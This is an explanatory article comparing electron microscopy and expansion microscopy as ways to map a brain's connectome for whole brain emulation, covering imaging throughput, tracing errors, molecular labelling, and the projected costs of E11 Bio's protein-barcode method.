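# Scanning a human brain for emulation: electron microscopy versus expansion microscopy

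## What a brain scan must record, and how electron microscopes do it

Whole brain emulation is the proposal to build a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's internal workings at a chosen level of detail. Nobody has yet done this for a mouse, let alone a person. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation, which it defines as matching a brain's outputs without necessarily reproducing their causes. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style very well, but it will most likely invent an answer to a question about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, because a diary holds far less information than the brain that produced it. An emulation therefore requires a scan of the brain itself.

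The scan mainly has to supply a connectome, a map of all the neurons in a brain (or a piece of tissue) and the synapses between them. A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes signals to another. Signals usually leave a neuron along its axon, a fibre that can be very long and thin, and arrive at the branching dendrites of the next neuron. A connectome does not record how strong each synapse is or how readily each neuron fires, so an emulation will probably also need some record of the molecules present to determine these.

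Two kinds of microscopy could provide such a map. Electron microscopes form images with electrons instead of light. They are the only instruments that have produced the connectome of an entire nervous system, as Zheng, Own and colleagues note in *Fast imaging of millimeter-scale areas with beam deflection transmission electron microscopy* (2024). Expansion microscopy is a newer method in which researchers swell the tissue inside a gel until a light microscope can resolve its fine detail.

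### From tissue to wiring diagram

The procedure destroys the brain and begins after death. Yin, Brittain and colleagues (2020) describe it for a mouse in *A petascale automated imaging pipeline for mapping neuronal circuits*. They first pumped aldehydes through the animal's blood vessels to fix the tissue (chemically lock its structure in place). They then soaked slabs of brain in osmium, then uranium and lead. These heavy atoms collect mainly on membranes and scatter electrons strongly, so the outline of every cell shows up dark. Finally, they set the tissue in resin to make it hard enough for a diamond knife to cut into slices 40 nanometres (nm) thick, roughly a two-thousandth of the width of a human hair.

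A microscope at this magnification captures only a tiny patch at once, so it photographs each slice as thousands of overlapping tiles. Software stitches the tiles into one picture per slice and aligns the slices into a stack. In the next step, segmentation, neural networks divide the stack into separate cells. Other networks find the synapses and work out which two cells each one joins. Proofreaders then correct the mistakes, which are mostly splits, where the software has broken one neuron into pieces, and mergers, where it has joined two neurons into one. Reducing one kind of mistake tends to increase the other. Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues (2024), in *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*, compared two settings of their software on 104 human cells. The cautious setting left 257 mergers and 504 splits to correct per cell, while the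 bolder one left 400 mergers and 238 splits.

### How fine the images must be

The thinnest axons are about 50 nm across, and the synaptic cleft, the gap between the two cells at a synapse, is 20 to 30 nm wide. Tracing these axons and recognising the clefts requires an image with detail finer than those widths. Microscopists describe the fineness of a three-dimensional image by the size of its voxels, the smallest boxes of tissue that get their own value, and tracing neurons usually requires voxels of 10 to 20 nm. Collins, Huffman and Koene (2024), in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, put the limit at 18 nm for cubic voxels. For flat slices, they accept 13 nm within the slice and 46 nm in depth because several groups have traced neurons successfully at about those sizes.

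Resolution is the smallest distance at which two features can be told apart. It can be coarser than the voxel size, because a blurred image can have very small voxels. Collins and his co-authors use voxel size as a stand-in for resolution because many studies never measure resolution. They treat the resulting figures as best cases, since whether an axon can be followed also depends on contrast and how even the stain is.

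The quantity of data follows from the volumes. A cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ voxels of 10 nm. A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 mm³, which makes 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels. A human brain is about 1.2 million mm³:

1.2 × 10⁶ mm³ × 10¹⁵ voxels per mm³ = 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels

At one byte per voxel, that is 1.2 billion terabytes before compression. Voxels of 20 nm would cut the number of voxels by a factor of eight, to 1.5 × 10²⁰. There is some room to use larger voxels, because laboratories often record at a finer resolution than their software needs. Zheng and colleagues cite evidence that images reduced to 8 or 16 nm per pixel are good enough for segmentation.

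### Slices on tape

Serial-section electron microscopy cuts the tissue into slices first and images them afterwards. The older way to image a slice is transmission. A broad beam of electrons passes through the slice and casts an enlarged image on a screen, which a camera photographs. The method is fast mainly because the camera captures every pixel in the frame at once. The slice must rest on a support that electrons can pass through. Large projects use GridTape, a tape with a row of small windows, each covered by a thin film and marked with a barcode. An automatic slicer lays one slice over each window, and the tape then runs through the microscope from reel to reel.

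Yin and colleagues built their system from 1980s-era microscopes, which cost about $125,000 each second-hand, and spent about as much again on a larger screen, a better camera, a fast stage and the tape mechanism. Five of these machines imaged a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex in almost six months, using pixels of about 4 nm and slices 40 nm thick. The images took up 2 petabytes (2,000 terabytes). Each square millimetre of slice required more than 5,000 separate images, or tiles, with the first cameras and about 2,600 after an upgrade. Each machine captured 0.5 billion pixels per second while its camera was exposing, but averaged 0.1 billion over continuous running. That average excludes repairs and stoppages, which kept the machines idle about a third of the time.

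Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) published the map made from those images in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, as part of a project called MICrONS. The volume contains more than 200,000 cells and about 524 million detected synapses. In test samples, 96% of the detections were real, and the software found 89% of the synapses present. Before the mouse died, the team also recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons while it watched videos, and they matched many of those recordings to individual cells in the map. This pairing is valuable for emulation because modellers can check their predictions against the recorded activity, which they couldn't do with a wiring diagram alone.

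Much of the lost time in the mouse project was spent moving the slice. After each tile, the stage shifted and then needed around a tenth of a second to stop vibrating. Zheng's group at Princeton reduced this delay by moving the beam between tiles. Electromagnets above the slice steer the electrons to a neighbouring patch and magnets below it steer the image back to the camera, so the microscope takes nine tiles for each movement of the stage. The average rate rose to 0.3 billion pixels per second, three times that of the earlier machines. At that rate, the group calculated, four such microscopes could image a cubic millimetre in 24 days of uninterrupted running, or in 37 days if they ran 65% of the time. Each microscope would image about 0.3 mm³ a month in the first case and 0.2 mm³ in the second.

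Both figures are projections. The group had imaged over 3,000 slices of mouse hippocampus, each 1 mm² in area, for a total of about 0.13 mm³. One or two of its four microscopes were usually out of use for repairs or testing, and the software for long unattended runs was still unfinished.

A scanning electron microscope instead sweeps a narrow beam across the surface of the slice and detects the electrons that come back, one pixel at a time. The slice can therefore lie on a solid backing, which is sturdier than a film over a window, but a single beam is slow. *High-resolution, high-throughput imaging with a multibeam scanning electron microscope* (Eberle, Mikula and colleagues, 2015) introduced a faster instrument, which uses 61 beams to record 61 adjacent images at once. A 91-beam version is now on sale.

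Shapson-Coe and colleagues used the 61-beam instrument on a piece of human temporal cortex that surgeons had removed from a 45-year-old woman to reach the source of her epilepsy. They cut 5,019 slices with an average thickness of 33.9 nm and imaged them with 4 nm pixels. The imaging took 326 days, according to Collins and colleagues. The 1.05 mm³ volume is a sheet about 3 mm tall, enough to span every layer of the cortex, but only 0.17 mm thick, because the method was too slow to image more. It holds about 57,000 cells and 150 million detected synapses. The detector did worse here than in the mouse, missing 11% of excitatory synapses and 35% of inhibitory ones.

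### Milling a block with an ion beam

Slicing makes the image much coarser in depth than within each slice. With voxels of 4 × 4 × 40 nm, a 50 nm axon running parallel to the cut appears in only one or two slices, and software easily loses track of it. Knives cannot reliably cut slices much thinner than 30 nm.

One way round this is to image the face of the block before cutting off each layer. Denk and Horstmann (2004), in *Serial Block-Face Scanning Electron Microscopy to Reconstruct Three-Dimensional Tissue Nanostructure*, put a slicer inside the chamber of a scanning electron microscope, which imaged the exposed surface after every cut. Focused ion beam scanning electron microscopy, or FIB-SEM, replaces the knife with an ion beam that removes a few nanometres at a time. If the beam removes 8 nm per pass and the pixels are 8 nm wide, the voxels are cubes and the resolution is the same in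 every direction. The same axon now appears in about six layers whichever way it runs, and segmentation and proofreading go faster.

This method is slow. The microscope has a single beam, and a millimetre of depth takes 125,000 rounds of imaging and milling, compared with 25,000 slices at 40 nm each. In *A connectome of a learning and memory center*, published in 2017, a block of fly brain measuring 40 × 50 × 120 micrometres (µm) took five weeks. Making the block wider leads to uneven milling, because the ions travel almost parallel to the surface and lose energy on the way across. Milling also destroys each layer, so a bad image can't be retaken afterwards. Slices can be imaged again, and Yin and colleagues did this for about 10% of theirs.

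Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*) got around the width problem by cutting the nervous system of a male fruit fly into 66 slabs, each 20 µm thick, with a heated knife. Seven FIB-SEM machines then imaged the slabs separately over 13 months, and software flattened the cut faces and rejoined them. The images cover 0.082 mm³, of which 0.054 mm³ is tissue, in voxels 8 nm across. Each machine read 3 million pixels per second, so scanning the 160 trillion voxels of the final volume would take all seven about 88 days. Most of the 13 months must therefore have been spent on milling, handling and downtime.

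The last column of this table is worked out from the others.

| Tissue | Instruments | Voxel (nm) | Volume | Imaging time | Volume per instrument per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse visual cortex | 5 transmission microscopes | 4 × 4 × 40 | about 1 mm³ | almost 6 months | 0.03 mm³ |
| Human temporal cortex | 1 scanning microscope, 61 beams | 4 × 4 × 34 | 1.05 mm³ | 326 days | 0.1 mm³ |
| Male fly nervous system | 7 FIB-SEM machines | 8 × 8 × 8 | 0.082 mm³ | 13 months | 0.0009 mm³ |

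Each FIB-SEM machine was more than thirty times slower than a single transmission microscope. Voxel size does not explain the difference, since FIB-SEM's 8 nm cubes and the transmission microscopes' 4 × 4 × 40 nm boxes have nearly the same volume.

Two newer designs aim to keep the fine depth resolution but work faster. Gas-cluster milling sends a gentler beam straight down onto the surface, so it should wear away a face of any width evenly. The other starts with slices 100 to 10,000 nm thick, which are far easier to handle than 40 nm ones, and alternates multi-beam imaging with milling by a broad ion beam. Collins and colleagues consider both promising, though neither has yet produced a dataset on the scale of those in the table.

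As of 2026, the fly map is also the largest finished map of a whole nervous system, with 166,691 neurons. Its final version came out in September, when Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* called it the largest brain map to date. The mouse volume has more cells and over ten times as much tissue, but it covers only part of a brain, and proofreaders had worked on the axons of 1,433 of its neurons by late 2024. Berg and colleagues report that even in the finished fly map, only 40% of the detected connections have a proofread neuron at both ends. The rest involve at least one stray fragment. A human brain has about 22 million times the volume of the tissue they mapped.

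Davi Bock's laboratory took the 21 million transmission electron microscope images behind the map of the female fly brain published in 2024. According to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026), he now plans to run smaller comparative projects for researchers who don't have such microscopes.

### Lost slices and missing molecules

Cutting is faster than imaging, but it is the step where tissue goes missing. During the mouse project, people watched the slicer in shifts around the clock for 12 days, ready to stop it if several consecutive slices were at risk. They cut 27,972 slices and imaged 26,652. Bae and colleagues then built their reconstruction from a run of about 20,000, chosen because it had no two neighbouring slices missing and only about 0.1% missing overall. They did not try to segment places where tissue was missing or hidden over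 several slices.

A single lost slice leaves a 40 nm gap, which software can often bridge. Wider gaps are harder to bridge, because a thin axon can shift sideways by more than its own width and reappear among several others that look just like it. A human brain is roughly 15 cm long, which makes 3.75 million slices. If 0.1% of them were lost, an axon running from end to end would cross about 3,750 gaps. If slices were lost at random, only about four of those gaps would be two slices wide, but a slipping tape or a damaged knife tends to spoil several slices in a row.

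No knife could cut slices of that size anyway. The largest slices that Collins and colleagues describe as reliable on tape are 3 mm square. Dividing a human brain into 3 mm cubes would give about 44,000 blocks, whose faces would all have to be matched up again. The mouse volume has a single joint, because the team had to re-trim the block and change the knife partway through. They segmented the two resulting sets of slices separately. People can trace neurons across the border by hand.

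Folds do more damage than lost slices. When a slice creases as it settles on the tape, the crease hides the tissue inside it and shifts everything around it. Bae's team trained networks to correct the shift, but the hidden tissue can't be recovered, and large folds were the main cause of errors in their reconstruction. FIB-SEM avoids folds because it has no loose slices, but its results depend heavily on the quality of the sample. Berg's group dissected hundreds of flies, examined 44 of them closely with X-rays and imaged the best one. Anyone scanning a particular person's brain couldn't select a sample this way, because they would have only one specimen.

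The other limit comes from the stain, so better slicing would not help. Heavy metals show membranes, the small sacs of transmitter inside an axon and the dark thickening at a synapse, but they make very few molecules identifiable. Software can use a synapse's appearance to guess some of the missing information. Shapson-Coe and colleagues trained a network to sort synapses into excitatory and inhibitory, and it was right about 85% of the time. A similar network for the fly, trained on cell types whose transmitter was already known, predicts which of seven transmitters a neuron releases. Berg's group marked the serotonin and octopamine predictions as unclear because there was so little data to check them against. Receptor types, ion channels and the proteins that distinguish one class of cell from another are even harder to infer, and Zanichelli and colleagues count all of them among the things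 electron microscopy barely records.

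## How expansion microscopy works, and what molecules it can show

A light microscope cannot separate two points closer together than about 250 nm across the image, or about 550 nm in depth. This diffraction limit exists because light is a wave, so even a perfect lens spreads the light from a single point into a small blur. Several of the thinnest axons lying side by side would blur together.

Light microscopes can show where a chosen molecule is, which electron microscopes do badly. Biologists attach fluorescent dyes to antibodies, proteins that each stick to one target, and the target then glows. Expansion microscopy keeps this ability and enlarges the specimen so that the light microscope's blur hides less detail.

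### Swelling the tissue

Edward Boyden's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology introduced the method in 2015. In *Expansion Microscopy*, Chen, Tillberg and Boyden first used antibodies to mark the proteins they wanted to see. Each antibody carried a dye and a chemical anchor. They then soaked the tissue in sodium acrylate, an ingredient of superabsorbent materials, and triggered a reaction that linked it into a gel. The gel formed inside the cells as well as between them, and the anchors bonded to it. They used an enzyme to chop up the tissue's own proteins, which would otherwise have resisted stretching, and then added water to make the gel swell.

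The gel's chains carry negative charges, which draw water in and push the chains apart until the links between them stop the swelling. The brain slices grew to four or four and a half times their original length in every direction, and growth of four and a half times increases the volume about 90-fold. Gao, Asano and Boyden (2017), in *Q&A*, compare the process to drawing a picture on a balloon and blowing it up, which moves the specks of ink apart but keeps their arrangement. The swollen gel is almost entirely water, which makes it transparent, so a microscope can image deep into it.

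The effective resolution, measured in the original tissue, is roughly the microscope's resolution divided by the expansion factor:

4.5-fold: 250 nm ÷ 4.5 ≈ 56 nm sideways, and 550 nm ÷ 4.5 ≈ 122 nm in depth

16-fold: 250 nm ÷ 16 ≈ 16 nm sideways, and 550 nm ÷ 16 ≈ 34 nm in depth

Chen and his co-authors measured a lateral resolution of about 60 nm, close to the prediction. But the rule gives the best case. Gao and colleagues expected 15 nm from a 20-fold expansion and got 25 nm, because they had attached the antibodies before expanding the tissue. An antibody is about 10 nm long, so the dye sits slightly off its target, and the gel magnifies that offset. Adding antibodies after expansion avoids the problem, because in tissue expanded 16-fold, an antibody spans less than 1 nm of the original tissue.

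### Swelling it again, and staining everything

A 4.5-fold expansion is too coarse for tracing the thinnest axons where they are densely packed. Putting fewer links between a gel's chains lets it swell further, but also makes it softer and easier to tear. In *Beyond 4×*, Passmore, Serweta and Kapitein (2026) review single-gel recipes that nevertheless reach 10-fold and even 20-fold expansion. The 20-fold gel is prepared in a nitrogen-filled bag because oxygen spoils the reaction.

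The alternative is to expand the tissue more than once. After the first swelling, researchers usually set the sample in a gel that does not swell, which stops it from shrinking back. They then form a new swellable gel in the spaces that have opened up and add water again. The expansion factors multiply, so two rounds of 4.5-fold expansion give about 20-fold in total. Three rounds have reached about 50-fold.

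Dense reconstruction, the tracing of every cell in a volume, also needs a stain that shows every cell. The early method revealed only the proteins that researchers had chosen to label, and its enzyme destroyed much of the other protein. A later variant, pan-ExM, anchors proteins to the gel in bulk and softens the tissue with heat and detergent instead of an enzyme. A dye that binds to almost any protein then stains the inside of every cell. Other groups have stained the membranes with a probe that they add before the tissue swells.

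### Tracing every neuron with light

*Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* (Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues, 2025) introduced LICONN, which combines double expansion with a dense protein stain. Google Research's *A new light on neural connections* describes it as the first method to map all the neurons and connections in a block of mouse brain with a light microscope.

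The team pumped fixative through anaesthetised mice, cut the brains into slices 50 µm thick and expanded them about 16-fold. They imaged the slices with a spinning-disc confocal microscope, a common laboratory instrument that scans about 300 points at once and rejects out-of-focus light. The effective resolution was about 20 nm sideways and 50 nm in depth. The voxels measured 9.7 × 9.7 × 25.9 nm, within the limits Collins and colleagues set for tracing.

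The largest volume they imaged was a piece of mouse cortex measuring 396 × 109 × 22 µm, or about 0.001 mm³, which took 6.5 hours. A microscope running continuously at that pace would image about 0.1 mm³ a month. The 61-beam electron microscope averaged the same rate on human cortex over 326 days, but a 6.5-hour run is too short to predict the pace over a year.

To test the tracing, the team used mice in which a few neurons made a fluorescent protein. Two people traced 37 stretches of axon, 880 µm in total, from the general protein stain alone, and the team checked the result against the fluorescent protein. The tracers took one wrong turn. They did less well on spines, the small knobs on dendrites where most excitatory synapses sit, finding 259 of 289.

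Tavakoli and colleagues then trained the same kind of segmentation network that Google uses on electron microscope images, and tested it on 99 axons and dendrites that people had traced by hand. The first pass left 413 splits and no mergers. An automatic joining step cut the splits to 31, after which 92.8% of the traced paths were correct. Proofreading raised this to 95.6%. Most of the remaining error came from spines that the network had failed to label, about 8% of the total. They judge the automatic result comparable to the best from electron microscopy, but they compared it with published results from other tissue, and their test paths came from the same block as the training data.

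Labelled proteins show whether a synapse is excitatory or inhibitory. The team marked bassoon, which sits on the sending side of a synapse, together with SHANK2, which marks the receiving side of excitatory synapses. In other samples, they marked gephyrin, which marks the receiving side of inhibitory synapses. No synapse had both SHANK2 and gephyrin, so the two labels directly distinguish the two types. On 11 stretches of dendrite, about 90% of the inputs were excitatory. In the electron microscope images of human cortex, by contrast, software had to infer the type from the synapse's appearance.

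The researchers also labelled gap junctions, channels that let electric current pass directly from one cell to another. Electron microscopes need particularly high resolution to find these, and most connectomes omit them. The label targeted connexin-43, a protein that forms gap junctions between astrocytes, which are support cells. Gap junctions between neurons would probably be more useful for an emulation, but they need a different label.

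The microscope could record only a few colours at once, so the team trained a network to predict two of the proteins, bassoon and SHANK2, from the general stain. The team trained it on about 16,000 excitatory synapses in which they had measured both proteins. On new images, its predictions located excitatory synapses with an F1 score of 0.92, which combines the fraction of detections that are real with the fraction of real synapses that are detected. The score for the detector used on the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex also works out to 0.92. In one volume, the team combined the predictions with real labels for gephyrin and connexin-43 to show excitatory, inhibitory and electrical connections in the same piece of tissue.

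The volume is still tiny, about a thousandth of the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, has imaged about 0.01 mm³ of mouse hippocampus for its barcoding method, but at only 5-fold expansion. The US National Institutes of Health is paying the Allen Institute in Seattle to test whether LICONN can work on larger volumes. HigherGov's *Brain Connects* lists $4.3 million committed for August 2025 to May 2028. One goal is to expand a region larger than 1 mm³ by a factor of 16, which the institute says is about ten times the state of the art. Success would show that the chemistry works at this size, but imaging and tracing the whole region would be further tasks.

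### Which molecules a model needs

Modellers want to know which transmitter each synapse releases, which receptors detect it, which ion channels each neuron has and which class of cell it belongs to. The transmitter and receptors largely determine whether a signal excites or inhibits the next cell, how strongly and for how long. Ion channels govern when a neuron fires. Markers of cell class would let a modeller fill in properties that biologists have measured in other cells of the same class. Sneve and Piatkevich (2022), in *Towards a Comprehensive Optical Connectome at Single Synapse Resolution via Expansion Microscopy*, consider the molecular identity of individual synapses crucial to reconstructing circuits.

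Expansion microscopy can supply part of this list. Researchers can stain a sample for a few proteins, image it, wash the antibodies out and repeat with new ones. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a method called multiExR, which has recorded more than 20 proteins in one piece of mouse brain and aligned the rounds to within 25 to 39 nm. That is accurate enough to assign most proteins to the right synapse. But the brain uses hundreds of kinds of receptor and ion channel, and each round requires another full scan. Zanichelli's group estimates that staining a whole mouse brain this way would need a speedup of several orders of magnitude and more antibodies that work in expanded tissue.

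The alternative is to infer the molecules from shape. If this worked well enough, it would favour electron microscopy, which records shape in the finest detail and could then do without labels. There is some evidence that it can work. Neural networks can already predict a fly neuron's transmitter from electron microscope images. Tavakoli and colleagues got a similar balance of excitation and inhibition to the one from their labels when they instead sorted axons by whether they made synapses on the spines or the shafts of dendrites.

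Their protein predictions are weaker evidence than they look. Bassoon and SHANK2 are scaffolding proteins found at nearly all excitatory synapses, so a network that predicts them has mostly learned to find synapses, not which receptors a synapse contains or how many. The team did not attempt inhibitory synapses, whose structure is less distinct. Emulation poses a further problem, because a network trained on other brains will tend to predict what is typical for a synapse of a given shape and would miss any way in which the scanned person's synapses differ.

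A compromise would be to label small samples and use them to interpret much larger unlabelled scans. The Allen Institute plans to take a step in this direction by matching cell types identified with LICONN to wiring patterns in existing electron microscope data.

No one knows how much of this molecular detail an emulation needs. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, experts disagree on whether neurons and synapses are the right level of detail or whether a model must include individual molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues propose recording the electrical behaviour of neurons in a living mouse, then expanding the same tissue and mapping the receptors on the same cells. This could answer part of the question by showing how few markers are enough to predict what a synapse does. Until someone does such a study, it remains unclear how large an advantage the ability to label molecules is.

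### Both methods on banked human brains

The mice in these experiments had fixative in their blood vessels almost at the moment of death, but human brains are usually preserved later. *Expansion microscopy of banked brain tissue* (McKenzie, Keberle and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on donated brains from six people and two dogs, preserved between 40 minutes and 91 hours after death. The samples then spent one to 15 months in formalin before the tests.

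All eight samples expanded well, by 15 to 17.7 times, and synapses were easy to see. But every sample also contained rounded blank spaces, which were larger and more common after longer delays. Electron microscopy and expansion microscopy both showed similar spaces, which suggests that the tissue itself had changed. The team had hoped that the spaces were partly an illusion, because electron microscopy stains mainly fats and expansion microscopy stains proteins, so each could miss structures that the other shows.

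The most informative test used a 78-year-old man's brain, preserved four and a quarter hours after his death. The team picked 50 synapses in a FIB-SEM volume and 50 in an expanded volume, then traced the two fibres at each synapse as far as they could.

| | Expansion microscopy | FIB-SEM |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of the volume | 5.98 µm | 5.16 µm |
| Fibres followed through the whole depth | 1 of 100 | 6 of 100 |
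| Average depth followed | 0.89 µm | 1.10 µm |

Electron microscopy did slightly better, but neither result would be good enough to map a connectome, and one donor is too few to rank the methods. The result suggests that slow preservation can matter more than the choice of microscope, which is a problem for scanning brains already in storage.

Antibody labels for two proteins also suffered, giving clear signals at 4-fold expansion but much weaker ones at 16-fold. The team restored the signal for one of them, γ-protocadherin, by adding further layers of antibodies. They chose this protein because each neuron makes its own mixture of protocadherin variants, which might one day be used to identify the two ends of a broken fibre as parts of the same cell. Their antibody can't tell the variants apart, so for now this is only an idea. Several of the researchers work or have worked for the non-profit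 Sparks Brain Preservation, and others work for panluminate, the company that expanded the samples.

### Where the method breaks

Gels do not swell perfectly evenly. Gao and colleagues reported distortion of 1 to 4% over distances of tens to hundreds of micrometres. Smooth distortion of that size does little harm to a wiring diagram, because every axon still leads to the same place. It matters more for measuring synapses, because modellers may want to use a synapse's size to estimate its strength. In Tavakoli's samples, the expansion factor itself varied by about 11% around its average, or more than a third in volume. Researchers can correct for this by calibrating each sample against structures of known size.

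Local failures are worse. Passmore and colleagues report that nuclei and large protein complexes often swell less than the gel around them, and that a second expansion magnifies any unevenness left by the first. Cells can fracture if the tissue is not softened enough. A tear through a bundle of thin axons would cause the same problem as a fold in an electron microscope slice.

Staining becomes harder as the sample grows. A 16-fold expansion spreads the same molecules through 4,096 times the volume, so their glow becomes fainter. The heat that softens the tissue also destroys some antibody targets. Chemicals take longer to soak through thick samples. When Tavakoli's team moved from 50 µm slices to 300 µm ones, they used ten times as much of the anchoring chemicals and more than doubled the heating time. The images looked just as good, but the team did not repeat the full set of tracing tests.

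Another problem is that samples expanded 10-fold are fragile, according to *Expansion-assisted selective plane illumination microscopy for nanoscale imaging of centimeter-scale tissues* (Glaser, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2025). LICONN's three interlocking gels are sturdier, and its developers could slice them with an ordinary tissue cutter.

They needed to slice the gel because their lens could focus only 0.6 mm into it, equivalent to less than 40 µm of the original tissue. They imaged the top layer, sliced most of it off and imaged the next, always leaving a strip that appeared in both sets of images. The blade passed only through tissue they had already imaged, so nothing was lost. Swelling also reduces the effect of cutting errors, since a blade that is off by 16 µm in the gel is off by only 1 µm in the original tissue. After 12 rounds, they had a continuous volume 205 µm deep and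 could follow neurons from one layer to the next.

A whole human brain expanded 16-fold would be about 2.4 metres long and fill almost 5 cubic metres, so it would have to be cut up before it was expanded. Cutting its original 15 cm length into slabs 300 µm thick would produce about 500 slabs, compared with 3.75 million slices for electron microscopy. Each slab would then need about 18 rounds of imaging and shaving. Cutting the slabs is riskier than shaving them, because the blade passes through tissue that nobody has imaged yet. Tavakoli and colleagues demonstrated joins only within gel that had already expanded.

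Light can replace the blade for the later cuts. Collins and colleagues describe a gel that dissolves under ultraviolet light, which another group used to remove each layer after imaging it. That group imaged a mouse's olfactory bulb, about 32 mm³ before expansion, in 10 days. But they expanded the tissue only 2-fold and could not reconstruct some of the dendrites and synapses.

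## E11 Bio's protein barcodes and the cost of tracing neurons

For a mouse brain, proofreading would cost far more than imaging. E11 Bio hopes to avoid most of the proofreading by giving each neuron a protein barcode, a random combination of added proteins that marks all parts of the cell as belonging together.

### What a mouse connectome would cost

*Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report by the British medical research charity Wellcome, estimates that proofreading a mouse connectome made by electron microscopy might take about 100,000 person-years. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, so at 2,000 working hours a year, that is roughly three hours per neuron. This may be too low, since Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, puts the time at 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron, which is much smaller and has far fewer branches.

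In *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, Andrew Payne of E11 Bio (2024) breaks Wellcome's estimate down by stage: $300 million for five years of imaging, $400 million a year for two years of aligning and segmenting the images, and $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading. He also gives the proofreading cost as $2 billion a year for 7 to 15 years, but that would come to $14 billion to $30 billion, which does not match the first range.

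The proofreading total is probably correct. Schons takes the same $7 billion to $21 billion from the Wellcome report, along with $200 million to $300 million for running 20 electron microscopes for five years. The total also comes to $70,000 to $210,000 for each of the 100,000 person-years, a believable cost for skilled staff. On these figures, proofreading makes up 86 to 95% of the whole cost, slightly less than Payne's "more than 95%".

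Proofreading dominates the cost of tracing because more tissue means more errors, and a person has to find and fix each one. Park, Sheridan and colleagues (2025), in *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context*, note that proofreading about 1,500 cells in the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex took more than a million edits, or nearly 700 per cell. At that rate, a whole mouse brain would need about 47 billion edits.

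### How the barcodes work

According to Convergent Research's *E11 Bio*, the organisation was founded in 2021. It is based in Alameda, California, and developed its method, PRISM, with three university and institute laboratories, including Edward Boyden's. In December 2024, Payne predicted that a mouse connectome would be possible within five years at a hundredth of the present cost. Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* rounds the Wellcome estimate to $10 billion, which would put Payne's target at about $100 million.

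Biologists have long used fluorescent proteins to give neurons different colours. But microscopes can tell only a few colours apart, and seven proteins give just 128 combinations (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025, *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing*). RNA barcodes can be far more varied, but RNA does not fill the cell, so it can't show the cell's shape.

PRISM uses 18 versions of green fluorescent protein, which spreads throughout a neuron. Each version carries a different short tag that its own antibody recognises. Park's team made a mixture of viruses, each carrying the gene for one version, and injected it into the hippocampus of mice. Each neuron took up a random selection of the viruses and made the corresponding proteins. A neuron's barcode is the set of tags it has, which allows 2¹⁸ − 1 = 262,143 combinations, excluding the one with no tags.

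At least three weeks later, the team killed the mice, cut the brains into slices 50 µm thick and expanded them 5-fold. They stained up to six targets at once, imaged them, removed the antibodies with hot detergent and stained the next set. Each time, they stained one of the tags again to line up the images. Payne and colleagues describe seven rounds. Park and colleagues, in a fuller account, report eight rounds of antibody removal and 12 of imaging. The team imaged 23 targets in total: the 18 tags and five proteins found at synapses.

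During segmentation, the software compares neighbouring voxels by barcode as well as by shape, which helps it avoid merging two touching neurons. It then joins broken pieces that have matching barcodes and ends within about 10 µm of each other. This works even where the tissue between them is missing, because a neuron's mixture of tags stays much the same along its length. Park and colleagues found that each tag's brightness in the cell body agreed closely with its brightness at the far end of the same neuron (R² = 0.82).

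### The hippocampus pilot

The team tested PRISM on about 10 million µm³ of hippocampus (0.01 mm³, or about 1/50,000 of a mouse brain). The voxels measured 35 × 35 × 80 nm. The volume contained 298 cell bodies, of which 146 had at least one tag. Of the tagged cells, 80% (about 40% of all the cells) had a barcode that no other cell in the volume shared.

To measure the benefit of the barcodes, the team first ran their software on the fluorescent protein alone. They scored it by how far it could follow a neuron before making an error, as a fraction of the greatest possible distance. The score was 0.046. Using the barcodes in segmentation raised it to 0.18, about four times as high. Park and colleagues report a total improvement of about eightfold when the rejoining step is added. They tested that step on a smaller region, where it raised the score from 0.45 to 0.61, or about 1.4-fold. Multiplying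 the two gains gives less than eightfold, so the reported figure must come from a different comparison.

Rejoining reduced the team's score for splitting errors from 0.144 to 0.057 but raised its score for false mergers from 0.010 to 0.029, because some neighbouring neurons had similar barcodes.

The cost of proofreading depends more on the number of edits than on the distance traced. Using barcodes in segmentation cut the edits needed in the test region by about half, from 1,466 to 690, before any rejoining. The comparison was with a single-colour image from the same light microscope, so it does not show that PRISM makes fewer errors than the best tracing from electron microscopy.

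The pilot was also easier than dense reconstruction. Half the cells had no tags and stayed dark, which left more space between the visible ones. If a random half of the neurons in a brain had tags, only about a quarter of the connections would join two tagged neurons. The pilot's voxels were too coarse to trace everything, with more than 12 times the volume of the largest flat voxels that Collins and colleagues accept.

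Software used the synapse labels to find about 9 million excitatory synapses, with an F1 score of 0.95. The density of these synapses matched earlier estimates from electron microscopy. Assigning each synapse to the right neuron was harder, with a score of 0.85.

### Testing the hundredfold saving

Payne expects savings at every stage. Light-sheet microscopes, which image a transparent sample one thin plane at a time, would match the speed and resolution of electron microscopes at a tenth of the cost. More efficient software would cut the cost of segmentation by a factor of 10 to 100, and barcodes would eliminate most proofreading. This table shows the Wellcome figures with his savings applied, under the generous assumption that no proofreading is needed.

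| Stage | Electron microscopy | Saving | Cost with PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $300 million | 10-fold | $30 million |
| Alignment and segmentation | $800 million | 10- to 100-fold | $8–80 million |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | all of it | $0 |
| Total | $8–22 billion | | $38–110 million |

The total fits the $100 million target with almost no margin. If people still had to do 1% of the proofreading, that would add between $70 million and $210 million. Even a 99% cut in human proofreading is far beyond what the pilot showed.

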